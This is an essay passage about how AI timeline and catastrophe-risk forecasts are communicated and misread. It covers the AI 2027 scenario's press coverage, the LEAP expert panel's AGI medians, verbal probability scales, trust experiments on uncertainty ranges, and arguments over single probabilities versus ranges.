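*AI 2027* takes its name from the year its team thought most likely, which, as explained earlier, can come well before the median. When they began writing in early 2024, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team mentioned the change in a footnote and considered moving the story back a year, but decided this would take a lot of work without changing its implications. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says they wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were.

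The precautions didn't work. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". A median of about 2030 still leaves a substantial chance of AGI before President Trump's second term ends in January 2029, but Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the new estimate to mean that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in that term. Marcus was more convincing about the scenario's influence, since Vice President Vance had mentioned it by name and a White House adviser was now complaining about it. If officials had planned around 2027 as a fixed date, they had missed the footnote.

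On November 22 Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the most likely year to the top of the scenario, "to prevent misunderstandings". Six weeks later the press misunderstood it anyway. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that the Irish Examiner reran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie called the timeline a "deadline" in *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* acknowledged that 2027 had never been a certainty but called it a "central estimate", although Kokotajlo had just written that the team's timelines were already longer than that when they published. The eWeek article also put superintelligence at about 2034.

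AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in news coverage of the group's forecasts. Several outlets implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The outlets also compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new model's output of 2034, which suggests a delay of seven years. They attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website was showing Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The authors wrote to every outlet and report that only one replied, denying that its article contained any error.

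The authors accept some of the blame because they had not made their old medians or their new most likely year easy to find. Most people who hear of a forecast see only its title or a headline, so a date in either one needs its probability beside it.

### Scenarios that readers took for predictions

Climate scientists had the same trouble with a scenario that had no assigned probability. RCP8.5, the highest of the four emissions pathways that modellers prepared for the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment, assumes no new climate policy and a huge expansion of coal. Its creators meant it as a high-end case, but many later studies compared it with a low-emissions pathway and labelled it "business as usual", which readers took to mean the expected future. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in *Nature*, because the pathway required coal use to grow about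 fivefold by the end of the century. Others replied that total emissions so far had stayed close to it. Both may be right, because a pathway can match past emissions and still be unlikely to match emissions through 2100.

In February 2026, an AI scenario from Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, appeared to move the stock market. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares is 38% below its peak. The introduction calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) nevertheless stated in its headline that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%".

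Citrini published its memo on a Sunday, and the next day the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points. DePorre (2026) blamed mainly the memo in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, but noted that the market was already nervous. Bloomberg wrote in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that some listeners took for news. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal based on current economic data (Fortune, 2026).

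Some of the press treated the memo as a forecast, but the evidence that investors did is weak. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) asked whether the sell-off was really about AI, and we can't know what shares would have done that Monday without the memo. The fall was less than 2%. Suppose investors had never considered such a crisis, and the memo led them to raise their estimate of its probability by four percentage points. If the crisis would cut share prices by 38%, that change alone would justify a fall of about 1.5% (0.04 × 38%). The fall is therefore consistent with investors treating the memo as a possibility they had overlooked.

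### What "AGI by 2050" leaves out

Survey results are also easy to misread when a forecast date assumes that the event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in spring 2026, the median expert on its LEAP panel gave 2050 as the median year for AGI. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and 2050 answers only that second question. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, we can treat the two answers as one distribution and multiply the probability for that year by 0.8.

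| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That year is about 2057, halfway between the rows for 2050 and 2065. Reporting the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" puts the median about seven years too early and omits the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

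The calculation is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 30%. Asked how likely it is to arrive by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, they answer, in the same order, 10%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the experts' individual chances are 10%, 40% and 27%, so the true median is 27%. The institute could avoid this error by calculating each person's overall chance before taking the median.

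The forecast also depends on how the panel defines AGI. The system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

Giving only a single year also leaves out how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If everyone on a panel gives AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, the average is the same as if half the members say 5% and half say 75%. In the second case, anyone using the forecast should find out what the two halves disagree about before relying on the average.

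Forecasters should give the probability of an outcome by earlier dates as well as by the distant one. The median expert in the 2025 paper gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Todd reported that by October 2026 AI seemed to have solved one. If the proof holds up, the forecast isn't wrong, but anyone who read it as "around 2040" was badly misled. Giving the chance by 2030 as well would have shown whether the panel had considered an early success.

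When an effect has no single arrival date, a forecaster can assign probabilities to possible outcomes instead. The institute did this with the statistician Nate Silver's scale of how much technologies change society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it would compare with the rise of humans. That leaves 30% for anything smaller. Such forecasts would be hard to score, but they show how much weight the experts put on both extremes. The forecasts also changed quickly, with the most common first choice among superforecasters moving from the level of credit cards in mid-2025 to the level of electricity nine months later.

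### Why "likely" is not enough

Many organizations use words instead of numbers for distant risks, partly to avoid what *Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 study, calls "false precision". The IPCC gives each of its words a range, such as at least a 66% chance for "likely" and at least 90% for "very likely". Other bodies define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares their scales and shows that "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO. Of these three scales, only the IPCC's counts a 95% chance as "likely".

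Most readers don't know any of these scales. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, from the American environmental news service FERN, only 27% of the study's roughly 10,000 participants read the terms as the IPCC meant them. That rose to 40% when they saw the numbers too.

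Adding numbers to words such as "likely" helped, but most people still misread the statements. Even so, EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports unanimous criticism in the research of using words alone. People's interpretations of different terms overlap heavily, and some people rank the terms in the wrong order. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow a term's standard range where the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

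Words are especially imprecise for the small probabilities that people assign to AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%, so it would apply to both figures despite the eightfold difference between them.

People misjudge numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which is nearly the chance of rolling a six on a die. Printing a familiar comparison like that beside the number would help more than adding an adjective.

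### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters sometimes leave out ranges because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average ratings, where higher means more trust.

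| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on people's trust in the number or in the writers, but the vague sentence reduced trust in both. In a second experiment, the vague sentence again reduced trust in the number, but not in the writers. Across five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, the best format was a figure marked as an estimate with its range beside it, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*.

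Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) ran a survey experiment with more than 10,000 people and found that giving ranges around Covid-19 statistics might slightly lower trust in the numbers. In older studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

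These experiments mostly concern facts about the present, which someone could in principle check. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes the closest evidence on forecasts, a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw a single number. The ranges tested were also narrow by the standards of AI forecasts. The unemployment range extends about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas Lifland's 10–90% range for an automated coder ran from 2027 to 2070. Nobody seems to have tested how people react to a range that wide. It may well reduce trust in the forecaster, but if people trust a forecast of the 2040s less once they see how uncertain it is, they have understood the forecast.

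### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against probabilities of catastrophe

Some critics think probability estimates for the most extreme outcomes are too unreliable to guide policy, however they are worded. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them.

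Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster must therefore be able to explain any estimate that leads to a restriction. This is plausible for a law that bans some AI models, but a government that does nothing may also expose people to a danger they never agreed to. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, which is a political judgment that their evidence about forecasting can't settle.

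They then consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor guides to whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to AI like today's.

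A forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a reliable model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and nuclear test data also indicate how large an impact would ruin the world's farming. Forecasters have nothing comparable for AI. For example, Bates calculates a headline estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, but the inputs are people's judgments.

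That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or below. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers guesses. But officials can sometimes decide without settling on a single estimate. Suppose they judge that an emergency-response agency is justified if the chance of extinction is above 0.1%, and a ban on advanced AI only if it is above 5% (both thresholds are invented). At least three-quarters of the AI experts and half the superforecasters would then support the agency, but the experts would split over the ban.

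Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whose guess to trust, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophe, and because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better.

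This overstates how hard it is to test forecasts of rare events. If two forecasters predict the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones, and a rough calculation suggests it would take about 80,000 questions to tell the forecasters apart. About 800 are enough if every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%. A simpler check can detect overestimates. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and those forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The objection that forecasting skill may not carry over to other subjects is much stronger, because even a perfect record on 300 rare events would be little evidence that the forecaster understands superintelligence.

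Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is world-changing are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They say there are also reasons for underestimation, but leave them out of the essay. They would trust superforecasters over AI experts on this subject. The tournament's later results weaken the case for that, because the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, though this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger.

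One essay concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied that uncertainty means the risk could also be high, and suggested that policies should help in that case too. The essay also claims that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make people accountable for what they say about AI progress and can be used alongside scenarios.

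Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom, however accurate, already includes a guess about what people will do, so it can't show an official how much a policy would change the risk. If everyone expected a space agency to deflect an approaching asteroid, the forecast chance of disaster would be close to zero, but the agency would still need to deflect it. I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% should not go straight into a cost-benefit calculation, but their argument doesn't justify governments acting as if the figure were zero. A forecast would be more useful if it gave two probabilities, one if the policy is adopted and one if it isn't.

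### One number or a range

When evidence is thin, perhaps forecasters should give a range of probabilities, such as 30–70%, instead of a single one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for a Georgetown University research center, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the 1/6 "belief", meaning the strength of the evidence for a star, and the 4/6 "plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against.

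Lohn applies his method to an expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 25%. The expert might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing towards extinction and three-quarters against. Or they might have almost no evidence, split in the same one-to-three ratio, which would give a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which is the case. But the method doesn't add any evidence, and an expert who can't defend 25% may find it no easier to defend 0.1%.

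The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that a rational person should assign a single probability to an outcome, even when the evidence is weak. His example uses two bets offered one after the other, adapted here as dollar bets on AGI arriving by 2040.

| | AGI by 2040 | No AGI by 2040 | Average result if the chance is 30% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | +7.50 | −2.50 |
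| Bet B | +15 | −10 | −2.50 | +7.50 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Anyone who takes both bets wins \$5 whatever happens, so it would be silly to refuse both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But someone whose range is 30–70% can't say that either bet is good, so it seems reasonable for them to refuse A, and then to refuse B.

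Governments could make the same mistake. A ministry might reject a retraining program because AGI may not arrive by 2040, then reject a new medical school because AGI may arrive by then, even though funding both would have been better than funding neither.

Defenders of ranges reply that people should choose between whole plans, and that nobody should plan to refuse both bets, because taking both is better at every probability in the range. Elga objects that a bet someone has already refused should not affect what is rational for them now. Under the defenders' reply it does, since someone who refused A must take B, while someone with the same beliefs who was never offered A may refuse B. That is odd, but I don't think it rules out ranges, because people often have good reason to stick to a plan. It does show that anyone using a range should consider related decisions together.

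Supporters of single numbers can also explain why the amount of evidence matters. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Each has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin but about 92% for the other. Forecasters can show this difference by saying how much new evidence would change their number.

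Forecasters of the 2040s should report both a single probability and a range. A single probability can be scored and used in a bet, while the Brier score can't be calculated from a range such as "30–70%". The range shows how much to trust the probability, but only if the forecaster explains what it covers. It could be the spread of expert opinion, the results of different models, or the figures an informed person could defend. Long-range AI forecasts have been unstable. For example, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020.

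### A claim about 2040, rewritten

The claim "AI will probably match human intelligence by 2040" could refer to either a loose or a much stricter standard. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, to which forecasters gave a 96% chance, but the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Under the LEAP panel's much stricter definition of AGI, the same kind of calculation as before gives about 22% by 2040.

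The table shows what an invented forecaster might write instead.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Definition | A commercially available AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. |
| Conditions | The overall chance by the end of 2040 is 40%. It is 50% if nobody substantially slows AI development and 10% if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. |
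| Distribution | 10% by 2030, 25% by 2035, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2100, leaving 20% for later or never. |
| Range | An informed person could defend anything from 15% to 70% by 2040. |
| Source | Personal judgment. It starts from the LEAP panel's 22% and is higher because the panel has underestimated AI capabilities. No model produced it, and the forecaster has no record at this lead time. |
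| What would change it | There is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2030, employment in at least one of ten named US office occupations will be less than half its 2025 level. If so, the forecast for 2040 rises to 68%. If not, it falls to 28%. |

The probabilities have to be consistent. Weighted by likelihood, the forecasts under each condition average 40% (0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%), and so do the possible revised forecasts (0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 28%).

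Few newspapers would print the table, so the forecaster should also write the headline: "40% chance that AI outdoes top professionals at nearly all desk work by 2040, and 20% chance that it doesn't this century."
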